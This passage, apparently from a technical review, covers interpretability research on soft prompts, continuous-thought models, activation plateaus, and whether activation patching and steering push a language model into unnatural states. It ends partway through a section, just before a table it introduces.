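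It would be convenient if one could read a soft prompt by replacing each vector with the closest token. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the resulting text can be almost anything. They trained soft prompts p for five classification tasks, such as judging film reviews, while keeping them close to a chosen text. Their training loss was

task loss + γ · ‖p − E‖² / L,

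where E contains the embeddings of the chosen text, L is its number of tokens and γ was usually 0.01. The texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from The Pile, some of which contained computer code.

On average over the five tasks, the closest tokens overlapped 94 per cent with the chosen text, and accuracy was less than 2 per cent below that of soft prompts without this constraint. One prompt classified news articles with 89.2 per cent accuracy, although its closest tokens were an instruction to combine two facts. Another judged reviews on a five-point scale about as well as an unconstrained prompt, although its closest tokens formed a line of C++ code. Even when the text correctly described the task, the loss of accuracy was about the same, at 1.6 per cent.

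However, the overlap was below 60 per cent with prompts of only four tokens, and the remaining mismatches seem to contain traces of the task. In two published examples for film reviews, the word "terrible" replaced part of the original text, and in one for news classification, "Category" did.

Larger models lost less accuracy when the prompt was kept close to an unrelated sentence. On one review task, the loss was 1.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2 per cent in the largest. Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors share the same closest token and that a deep network can respond to them in very different ways.

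"Closest" here means the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with the vector. Doubling a vector doubles its dot product with every token's embedding, so the closest token stays the same however long the vector gets. A readable projection therefore doesn't prove that the soft prompt is near the text. The training loss penalized distance, but the accuracy and overlap figures don't measure how much distance remained.

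The result still complicates the idea that each token is surrounded by a region of embeddings that share its meaning, because being close to a token doesn't guarantee the token's usual effect. A small random change to an embedding usually leaves the model's definition intact, but a change chosen by an optimizer can apparently make the model perform an unrelated task while the closest token stays the same.

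### Getting a description from inside the model

In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest that the space between tokens is probably jagged, because the model never sees it in training. The smooth blends of apples and bananas are evidence against this, at least along straight lines between similar words. But a soft prompt may lie far from such lines, and Patel and colleagues point out that replacing its vectors with the closest tokens removes the performance gain.

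They also tried to make prompts both effective and readable. They searched for five-token prompts for a small GPT-2 model and rewarded those to which a larger GPT-2 assigned high probability. Without this reward, the small model classified film reviews with 81 per cent accuracy using the best prompt. With a small reward, accuracy fell to 71 per cent, and the prompt was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which still did not describe the task. Their test of soft prompts is hard to interpret. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 62 per cent with a soft prompt and 38 per cent without one. These figures add up to 100, so the soft prompt may only have switched the model from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

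In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) had more success with activation patching. They ran the model on a soft prompt and recorded its activations at one layer. They then gave the model a list of task descriptions followed by placeholder tokens, replaced the activations at the placeholders with the recorded ones, and let the model continue the list.

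Llama 2 7B described a soft prompt trained on film reviews as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions named all the possible labels and shared most of their words with a reference description. Descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate, in both Llama 2 and Llama 3. This suggests that the layers turn at least some of these unnatural inputs into activations that the model can use in another context.

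The list gives the method an advantage by showing the model what a description of a classification task looks like. Soft prompts are also trained to make the model produce the task's labels, so a patched activation may reveal words such as "positive" without containing a description of the task. Ramati and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions can't replace the soft prompts, and say they have not tested whether the described features cause the model's behaviour.

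In a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, some words are misleading clues to the answer. When the description of a soft prompt contained such words, the model was more likely to overpredict the answer associated with them. This is a correlation, but it links the description to a pattern of mistakes, which is more specific than the names of the labels.

### Models trained on continuous thoughts

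Some newer models learn to use input vectors that belong to no token. A standard model reasons by writing tokens and reading them back. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that choosing a token discards anything else the final activation represented, such as a second plausible step. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips this choice and uses the activation itself as the next input:

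z_t = h_(t−1),

where h_(t−1) is the last-layer activation at the previous position. These inputs are called continuous thoughts. According to *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), the model fills a fixed number of positions with them before it answers, and the training loss covers only the visible tokens of the answer. Training therefore shapes the thoughts and the model's response to them, but only through their effect on the answer.

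A standard model has only one input vector per token, but a continuous thought depends on the whole prompt, so there can be as many different continuous thoughts as there are prompts. They arise from ordinary text without any intervention, and the model is trained to use them. For such a model, an input that matches no token is not necessarily outside the training data, though a random vector still is.

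Continuous thoughts may lie far from the token embeddings. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) plots both along their three directions of greatest variation. The vectors at the thought positions overlapped with the token embeddings at the start, but were far from them after the reasoning steps. A three-dimensional plot can't show the full distance, and a few distant vectors can strongly influence which directions it uses.

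*Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) treats this gap as a defect, because the model was originally trained on inputs from the embedding table. It proposes combining the previous activation with information from the model's next-token probabilities. One way to use such probabilities is to take an average of the token embeddings, weighted by probability. But if a model assigns equal probability to four unrelated tokens, the average is only about half as far from the mean embedding as each token's embedding is. At roughly this distance, GPT-J could no longer define single words, so a model might need training to use such averages.

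*Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) more cautiously assumes that vectors near the embeddings of a written chain of reasoning remain meaningful, but not that arbitrary points in the space do. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes more ambitious uses, including keeping several candidate solutions open at once and combining text with images.

It is unclear how much these models rely on the vectors. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* reports that disturbing Coconut's thoughts had little effect on its answers, and suggests that the thoughts capture superficial correlations while the answers come mostly from the rest of the model. But a model could also use the thoughts and be unaffected by small disturbances to them. Replacing them with thoughts from a different problem would be a stronger test, because the new vectors would be of a kind the model normally produces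 but would contain the wrong information.

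## How outputs change when activations are moved

When an input moves along a path from one token embedding to another, the model's answer often changes within a short stretch of the path. Researchers have found the same pattern when they move activations inside the model. They call the areas where the output hardly changes "stable regions" or "activation plateaus".

### From one prompt to another

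Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues studied these regions in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They ran two prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token, which gave them two activations, A and B. They then ran the first prompt again, replaced A with

A + α(B − A),

and let the remaining layers continue from there. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the model has B in place of A. For 50 evenly spaced values of α, they measured how far the output had moved:

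d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖.

Here F stands for the rest of the model's computation on the first prompt, up to the last token's activation after the last layer.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The most likely next word is "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, d(α) stayed almost flat, jumped, and then stayed almost flat again. The difference between the scores of "quiet" and "a" followed a similar curve, so the jump reflects a change in the predicted word.

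For another pair, which ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance instead grew almost linearly with α. Janiak and colleagues conclude that "very" and "in" put the activation in two different stable regions, while "mist" and "dust" probably share one.

The straight line is weaker evidence than the jump. The researchers plotted d(α)/d(1), which always ends at 1, however little the output changed. Any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance, so two nearby activations would give a straight line even in the middle of a steep boundary. The size of d(1) would help tell these cases apart.

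The final token also matters a great deal. On the scale of d(α)/d(1), a straight line has a slope of 1. In a larger sample of prompts, pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, as did two Bible-like passages ending in "and", even when they had nothing else in common. Pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different tokens. Osman and colleagues likewise found that activations in early layers cluster by final word. The stable regions after the first layer may therefore reflect words more than the meaning of whole prompts, although "mist" and "dust" suggest that one region can contain several words.

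### Larger models and longer training

Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. They used five models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In both families, the jump was sharper in larger models.

OLMo models with random weights gave almost straight curves, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the jumps. The curves became steeper during training, and this steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one.

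With unrelated passages, the last position's activation at α = 1 comes from the second passage, while all earlier positions still belong to the first. Neither prompt produces this combination. The second flat stretch therefore shows that the output is stable around it, but that output may not match the model's normal prediction for the second prompt. The handmade pairs avoid this problem because their prompts differ only in the last token.

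Steeper curves could mean that a model has more regions or that its boundaries are sharper. The researchers took two-dimensional slices through three natural activations and coloured each point by how closely its output resembled the outputs at those three. In the untrained OLMo-7B, the colours blended gradually. As training progressed, solid patches appeared with increasingly sharp borders, and in a few slices one region seemed to split in two. A slice covers only two of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so it can't show how many regions there are.

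The researchers mention similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma", but give no details. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. The exception may have been a different version of Gemma, or it may depend on the method used to move the activation.

### Comparison with polytopes

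Stable regions seem to be much larger than polytopes, the regions in which a ReLU network is linear. Qwen2 doesn't use ReLU, but its MLPs contain gates that scale the output of other units, and the signs of these gates form a rough on-off pattern. Janiak and colleagues counted how many of the 4,864 gates in Qwen2-0.5B's last layer had different signs at the two ends of a path. Typically hundreds or thousands did, while the output jumped about once along the path. The count leaves out the other layers and any gate that flipped twice, so the path crossed even more polytope boundaries.

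However, the count doesn't show where on the path the gates flipped. If most flipped at the jump, each stable region might contain few polytope boundaries. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) counted sign changes step by step in GPT-2 Large and found more per unit of distance at the jump than elsewhere. Counting only the flips on the flat stretches would better test how many polytopes one region contains.

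### Plateaus around natural activations

In the earlier work on GPT-2, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) compared natural activations with artificial ones. They inserted activations from other texts into the smallest GPT-2 after its first layer and rotated them in random directions without changing their length, then did the same with random Gaussian vectors. For natural activations, the KL divergence from the unrotated output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves a vector by about 68 per cent of its length. The divergence rose immediately for the Gaussian vectors.

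KL divergence exaggerates the flatness because, for small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change, so a tenth of the change gives about a hundredth of the divergence. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, got a step-like KL curve even when they moved the final activation in a straight line, with no layers left to create a plateau. They therefore preferred the Euclidean distance between last-layer activations, by which the plateau looks like a gentle slope. The contrast between natural and Gaussian vectors is more informative than the shape of either curve, since KL divergence would distort both.

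Giglemiani and colleagues also built activations that resemble natural ones more closely. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the active features in a natural activation, then replaced each with another feature that is active about equally often, keeping the strength the same. In a more elaborate version, they also imitated the angles between the strongest feature and the others. They moved all these activations towards random targets and recorded when the output had moved by a fixed distance.

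Natural activations needed the largest push. The elaborate imitations needed about as large a push as vectors from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of natural activations, and the simpler imitations needed smaller ones. The researchers found that the autoencoder's own errors contributed little to the gap between natural activations and the imitations. Plateaus therefore seem to depend on how features combine in real text, in ways that neither covariance nor these imitations capture. But the experiment covers only one layer of one small model.

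### Why the direction matters

Heimersheim and Mendel reported that GPT-2's output changes after a smaller move when an activation is moved towards another natural activation than when it is moved towards a Gaussian vector. Giglemiani and colleagues found the same in 1,000 trials of each kind. The table shows how far, on average, they had moved the activation when the output changed fastest. Activations at this layer typically have a length of about 56.

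| Target | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Another natural activation | 20.6 |
| Elaborate imitation from autoencoder features | 21.7 |
| Simpler imitation from autoencoder features | 24.8 |
| Gaussian vector | 26.2 |

The elaborate imitations thus worked almost like natural activations as targets, although they lacked the plateaus of natural activations as starting points.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identifies a flaw in this kind of comparison. The direction from an activation x to a target y is y − x, so moving along it also removes part of x. Lee and Heimersheim instead tried y₁ − y₂, the difference between two unrelated activations. Moving along these directions changed GPT-2's predictions less, and it made little difference whether y₁ and y₂ were natural or Gaussian. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post saying he had become less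 confident in its results on directions.

The new directions still had more effect than directions chosen uniformly at random, which mostly miss the directions in which natural activations vary most.

This helps to explain why Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a uniformly random direction. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this result, but their new random directions had an effect much closer to that of the reconstructions. The two effects were nearly equal in layer 6, while results in other layers varied considerably. The reconstruction errors had looked unusually harmful largely because uniformly random moves change the predictions unusually little.

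Autoencoder errors are partly predictable, though. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of its length. A random direction with the right covariance reproduces only part of this structure.

Single autoencoder features were also more effective than uniformly random directions, but only some autoencoders had features that were more effective than the improved baseline. Features had more effect in autoencoders that use fewer features at a time.

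### How the layers build a plateau

To find which parts of GPT-2 Large produce plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim moved activations between prompts at different layers and recorded the result at every later layer. The plateaus became flatter and the jumps sharper with each layer between the move and the recording. Plateaus still formed when they moved an activation late in the model, though later layers had a weaker effect. Janiak and colleagues found a smoother but still clear jump in Qwen2-1.5B when they moved activations at the seventh layer instead of the first.

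Small effects from many layers can add up to a sharp jump. Let t be a point's position on the path, with 0 and 1 at the two natural activations, and suppose that each layer turns t into 3t² − 2t³. This moves points slightly towards the nearer end. A point at 0.4 goes to 0.35 after one layer, 0.28 after two and 0.03 after five, while a point at 0.5 stays where it is. The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 after one layer and 7.6 after five, so the change between the two ends becomes much steeper. Real layers don't follow this formula, but it illustrates how their effects can compound.

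Shinkle and Heimersheim tested which components were responsible for the plateaus by holding the outputs of either all attention steps or all MLPs at their average over the path. Fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely, while fixing the attention outputs made little difference. The MLPs were also most sensitive to small changes in their input at the point on the path where the output jumped.

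Part of a jump could come from the path itself. Along a straight path between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the vectors get shorter towards the middle, and their direction turns twice as fast there as at the ends. The next step depends almost entirely on direction. But Shinkle and Heimersheim still found jumps when they rotated the vectors without letting their length dip. They also got almost the same curves from a GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without layer normalization. That model was first trained with normalization, so one trained without it from the start might behave differently.

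### Noise from overlapping features

The main explanation for plateaus begins with superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, so each active feature also produces a weak false signal for others. If 50 features were active at strength 1, in random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, an inactive feature would typically show a false signal of size √(50/768), or about 0.26. Errors could accumulate if later layers computed with these false signals, so the theory predicts that the network suppresses them. A network that suppresses small signals would also suppress small pushes from an experimenter, which would create a plateau.

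The theory also predicts that a push along one feature has more effect than an equally long push split between two, because each half is more likely to stay below the threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They obtained candidate features by averaging the differences in activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated the activations of 30 short texts towards one candidate, another, or a mixture of both, and recorded the angle at which a late layer's response passed a threshold.

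Let x and y be the distances moved along two perpendicular directions when the response reaches the threshold, and x₀ and y₀ the distances needed along each direction alone. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, the mixtures lie on an ellipse and the single directions have no special status. If p is larger, activations have to be moved farther along a mixture than along a single direction. When both directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture requires 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the distance. The last column converts the average exponents for Gemma-2-9B into this extra distance.

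| Directions | Average p | 95% interval | Extra distance for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| Found by maximizing the change in a later layer | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The candidate features seem to have a special status, but the effect is small. For differences between matched prompts, p also stayed above 2 in the other five models, and in Gemma when activations were moved at layers 5, 10 and 20 instead of layer 2.

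Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent p is higher because their candidates only approximate the model's real features. In a small artificial network with known features, two layers and an unusual activation function, p was 3–3.4 for the real features and fell to 2.3–2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. This supports their explanation if language models work like this network. They also report that directions chosen to maximize p often don't behave like features, so a high p is not enough to identify one.

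The results don't establish superposition. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that plateaus and sensitive directions should appear in any model that works correctly and represents concepts as directions, whether or not the directions overlap. Heimersheim agreed that the results don't distinguish superposition from its absence, but still thought the results required some form of error correction. The later test has a similar limit because its 33 matched-prompt directions are far fewer than Gemma's dimensions, so they could have a special status even in a model without overlap.

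Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention two other possibilities. Training may make a model robust around familiar activations without any mechanism aimed at particular features. Or natural activations may lie near a manifold, and later layers may move slightly displaced activations back towards it. This would also be error correction, but it would depend on the shape of the whole region instead of on separate features.

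*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. This could help remove disturbances, but it happens during normal processing and doesn't by itself explain a plateau.

A stable output also doesn't prove that the model has erased a disturbance. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters by disturbing the attention and MLP outputs for a sentence at every layer, then scoring the models' answers to two-choice questions. If a model can recognize such noise, some information about it must reach the output. Comparing this with plateaus would require testing recognition at noise levels small enough to leave ordinary predictions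 unchanged.

### Boundaries of behaviour and the edge of the data

All these experiments find boundaries of behaviour, where a small movement changes the output a lot. These boundaries need not lie at the edge of the natural data. The path from "very" to "in" begins and ends at natural activations, so the jump in output along it separates two parts of the natural region. The points in between may or may not be natural.

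An activation can leave the region that human text produces without changing the model's behaviour. The extreme case is adding the same large number to every component, which layer normalization removes. Moving the activation far in a direction that later layers largely ignore would have a similar result.

The two kinds of boundary might still be related. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that the sensitive stretch between two plateaus might be where the path leaves the data manifold. They cite a study by Novak and colleagues, which found that neural networks are less sensitive near their training data. Consistent with this idea, GPT-2 was less robust around the Gaussian vectors and autoencoder imitations than around natural activations.

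Researchers could use a density model to test whether the density of natural activations dips where the output jumps. They would compute the density along many paths, some between activations for the same word and some between activations for different words. The two kinds of path would need to be equal in length, because the midpoint of a long path may have a low density whether or not the output changes there.

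## Whether interpretability interventions leave the natural distribution

Researchers mostly alter activations to learn how a model works. If replacing part of an activation changes the model's answer, they usually conclude that this part carries the information the model uses to answer. That conclusion is wrong if the altered activation triggers a computation that text never triggers.

Mishra and colleagues proved that prompts almost never reproduce a steered activation exactly, but some departures from natural activations are too small to matter. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) cite large departures from experiments that multiplied a feature's strength by up to 15, and ask when such departures make an experiment misleading.

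### Unnatural mixtures of natural activations

Activation patching can produce an unnatural activation even when every number in it comes from a real run. Suppose the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc. Its distance from the centre is r√2, about 41 per cent more than the radius.

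Grant and colleagues prove that some mixtures leave the natural region unless every value of each coordinate can occur with every value of the others. Among convex regions, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. The proof doesn't establish how often mixtures leave the region. When two points are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, about 10 per cent of their mixtures fall outside it. If the natural activations formed a thin circle instead, almost every mixture would fall outside it.

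They also measured the effect of three common methods on Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding difference-of-means vectors, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns which directions to patch by training a rotation of the activation space until swapping a few rotated coordinates between runs produces the answer a hypothesis predicts.

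For each method, Grant and colleagues computed the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. In all three cases, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations, though even a slight but consistent shift would exceed that baseline. They plot the distances without listing the values. They say that the result shows only that departures from the natural distribution exist, and doesn't invalidate the methods.

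### Harmless and pernicious departures

A departure v is harmless to claims about the rest of the network if the later layers ignore it. In symbols, if ψ is the computation from this layer to the output, then

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x)

for every natural activation x under study.

A patch can move activations outside the natural distribution without changing the model's output. Suppose text produces only two values for a pair of coordinates, (1, 1) for one kind of input and (5, 5) for another, and the later layers use only the sign of the second coordinate. Patching that coordinate from the first kind of input into the other gives (5, 1), which text never produces, but the output is the same as for (5, 5). The patch could still mislead a researcher who makes claims about a layer between it and the output, because the values there may change even if the output doesn't.

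A departure is pernicious if it produces the expected result through a pathway that natural activations leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four inputs and three ReLU units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network chooses class A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows show the result of adding this difference to the activations of class B.

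| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the network's output from B to A. But the first does so only through u₃, which no natural activation switches on, so its success is no evidence of how the network normally recognizes class A.

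The side effects may appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, whose score depends partly on a number from the context. After the first patch, the network switches to class C once this number exceeds 0.75. With the natural activations, it wouldn't switch below 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts where the number is below 0.75 would miss this change.

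They suggest projecting patched activations onto the convex hull of class A, and point out that the patch then no longer works. But this is a poor test in this example. Both patched activations project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural activations of class A. The network gives this average a score of zero because it doesn't treat the empty part of the hull as class A. The projection therefore also undoes the second patch, which used the same unit as a natural activation does.

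### Training interventions to stay close

To reduce departures in DAS, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to its training. For every patched activation ĥ, they average natural activations that have the values the patch is meant to produce. If c is this average, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c).

In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the share of patches that produced the expected answer.

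The results were more precise on artificial data with ten classes, two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise. Normal DAS training gave a distance of 0.032 along the meaningful features, and training with the penalty alone gave 0.007. The patches produced the expected class in 99.7 per cent of cases after normal training and 99.9 per cent after training with the penalty alone.

The penalty also helped when the directions were learned on some classes and tested on others. Across 30 training runs, a smaller distance in training went with higher accuracy on the new classes, and the distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy. But the slope was only −0.34, so a reduction as large as the one from 0.032 to 0.007 would correspond to a gain of less than one percentage point.

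The average c may itself be unnatural, for example if the natural activations form a loop. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that smaller departures reduce the risk of activating hidden pathways but don't eliminate it.

### The dispute over subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described one form of this problem, an "interpretability illusion" that can arise when a researcher patches only one direction of an activation.

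Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and later layers use only the second. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). The first coordinate is disconnected, since it differs between the prompts but can't affect the output. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is zero for both prompts. Replacing B's whole activation with A's therefore doesn't change the output.

Now the researcher patches only along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The activation of B becomes

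(−1, 0) + (v·A − v·B) v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The patch turns a difference in the disconnected coordinate into a change in the dormant one. This changes the output, so the diagonal seems to carry the information that distinguishes the prompts.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in many MLP layers. In the smallest GPT-2, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and then maps them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values have no effect on its output. They found an example in a task where the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. DAS identified a direction in an MLP that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed very little to the task.

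According to figures quoted in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), patching the direction reduced the difference between the two names' scores by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8 per cent.

Wu and colleagues disputed the interpretation in a 2024 reply. According to a one-line summary by Tanyel and Ayvaz, the reply argues that such effects can still be meaningful. In the example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −1), the opposite effect, so one could also say that the activation has two directions that both carry the information and whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues mention this description but find it implausible because it would require perfectly cancelling pairs in nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating parts of a model.

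On either description, the diagonal doesn't explain why the model answers the two prompts differently, because the whole activation makes no difference to the answer. The patch does show how the later layers would respond if the second coordinate ever changed.

Makelov and colleagues still accept some uses of subspace patching. They also used DAS to find a direction in the residual stream for the same task, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the model's mechanism. They argue that patching in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

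### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned patch with a whole-activation patch at the same place, which needs no training. If one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to roughly the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

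How far it can exceed the whole depends on the angle θ between two directions. One is the direction in which activations differ between the two kinds of prompt, and the other is the direction to which the output is most sensitive. For the last activation before the output, in tasks with two possible answers, the largest possible ratio is about

½ (1 + 1/cos θ).

The ratio is 1 when the directions coincide and 3.3 at 79.7 degrees, the median angle in their tests. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, the effect of the whole activation approaches zero, but part of it can still have a clear effect, as in the two-coordinate example.

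They trained DAS on this last activation in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. In 1,124 cases, a single direction could have a larger effect than the whole activation. With the usual objective, which rewards making the target answer more probable, the learned direction did so in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of the whole activation, the typical difference fell to 3 per cent. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective rather than the model.

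In six smaller models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the direction changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire prompt.

The comparison doesn't detect every illusion. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that in a toy model by Makelov and colleagues, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. A direction can also have a larger effect than the whole activation without being illusory. The direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in the residual stream reduced the difference between the names' scores by 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole activation.

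Patching whole activations can also be unnatural, because copying only some of a layer's positions mixes activations from two runs. In Pythia-410m, patching just the two words that express a review's sentiment changed the output about 20 per cent more than replacing the entire review did.

### Straight and curved steering

Adding a steering vector moves an activation along a straight line. If natural activations lie along a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Llama 3.2 1B, using prompts that are long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match that distribution.

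Researchers recorded a model's last-layer activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, and found that the activations formed a curve. They then tried to shift the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500. Moving the activations halfway along the straight line from those for 300 to those for 700 shifted the mean but made the predicted distribution much too wide. Moving them along a curve fitted to the average activations for each mean kept the standard deviation close to 100.

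The comparison favours the curve because it was fitted to natural activations for the intermediate means. It therefore inserts roughly what the model would compute for the desired answer. A fairer test would use means left out of the fitting. Sarfati and colleagues show the difference only in graphs, without a numerical score, and caution that the study covers only numerical prompts.

Leaving the curve doesn't necessarily widen the distribution. Apart from the final normalization, token scores are a linear function of the last-layer activation, so the midpoint of two activations produces the average of their scores. For two exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, averaging the log probabilities gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation, as intended. The widening therefore probably depends on details such as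 how the model scores numbers far from the mean.

Many recent steering methods no longer use a single fixed vector. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, list methods that rotate activations without changing their length (Spherical Steering), follow a curve (Curveball Steering), or move in several steps and recompute the direction each time (FlowSteer and ODESteer). Their own method, FLAS, trains a network v to choose each step from the current activation h_k, the time t_k and a written description c of the desired concept:

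h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, t_k, c),

where N is the number of steps and T controls the strength.

A language model scored the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for the concept, fluency and instruction-following. On concepts outside the training data, FLAS averaged 1.015 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, compared with 0.762 for describing the concept in the prompt. With the 9-billion-parameter version, the scores were 1.113 and 1.091.

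On the smaller model, a difference-of-means vector scored only 0.178 on concepts from the training data. That score is weak evidence about straight versus curved paths, because FLAS has nearly 100 million trained parameters and learned from examples of about 16,000 concepts.

In the fairest comparison, which varies only the number of steps, FLAS scored 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two, 1.015 with three and 1.020 with ten. A single step can only follow a straight line, and in the ten-step version the early steps pointed in quite different directions from the later ones. But extra steps also add computation, which could account for part of the gain.

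The results don't show that FLAS keeps activations in the natural region as it moves them. The language model receives only the final activation, so a single jump to the same point would have the same effect. Jin and colleagues train and evaluate FLAS on text. Unlike the diffusion model that Luo and colleagues used to repair steered activations, FLAS has nothing in its training that keeps activations natural.

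### What an unnatural state can show

The illusion and the hidden unit support the view that results from unnatural states don't describe normal operation. In both examples, the intervention had the predicted effect, but the explanation it suggested was wrong. Training a patch to have more effect can push the activation further in directions the model doesn't use when processing text, so a larger effect doesn't guard against this error.

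A successful intervention still shows that the changed activation can influence the output. Some questions also require an unnatural state. If two features always occur together in text, a researcher has to separate them to find out which one the model uses. Grant and colleagues likewise note that testing whether later layers ignore a direction requires moving activations along it.

These positions conflict only when researchers use the same experiment to support claims about both control and explanation. Controlling a model requires an intervention that works where it will be used, whether or not text could produce the activation. Explaining the model's answers to ordinary prompts also requires evidence that the same pathway is active without the intervention, and a successful patch of a learned direction doesn't provide that evidence by itself.

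### Checks for a careful study

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation next to every learned effect, with confidence intervals for both. They also fix all later attention weights at their original values to see whether the patch works by redirecting attention. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". An effect of 1 is as large as the effect of replacing the entire review.

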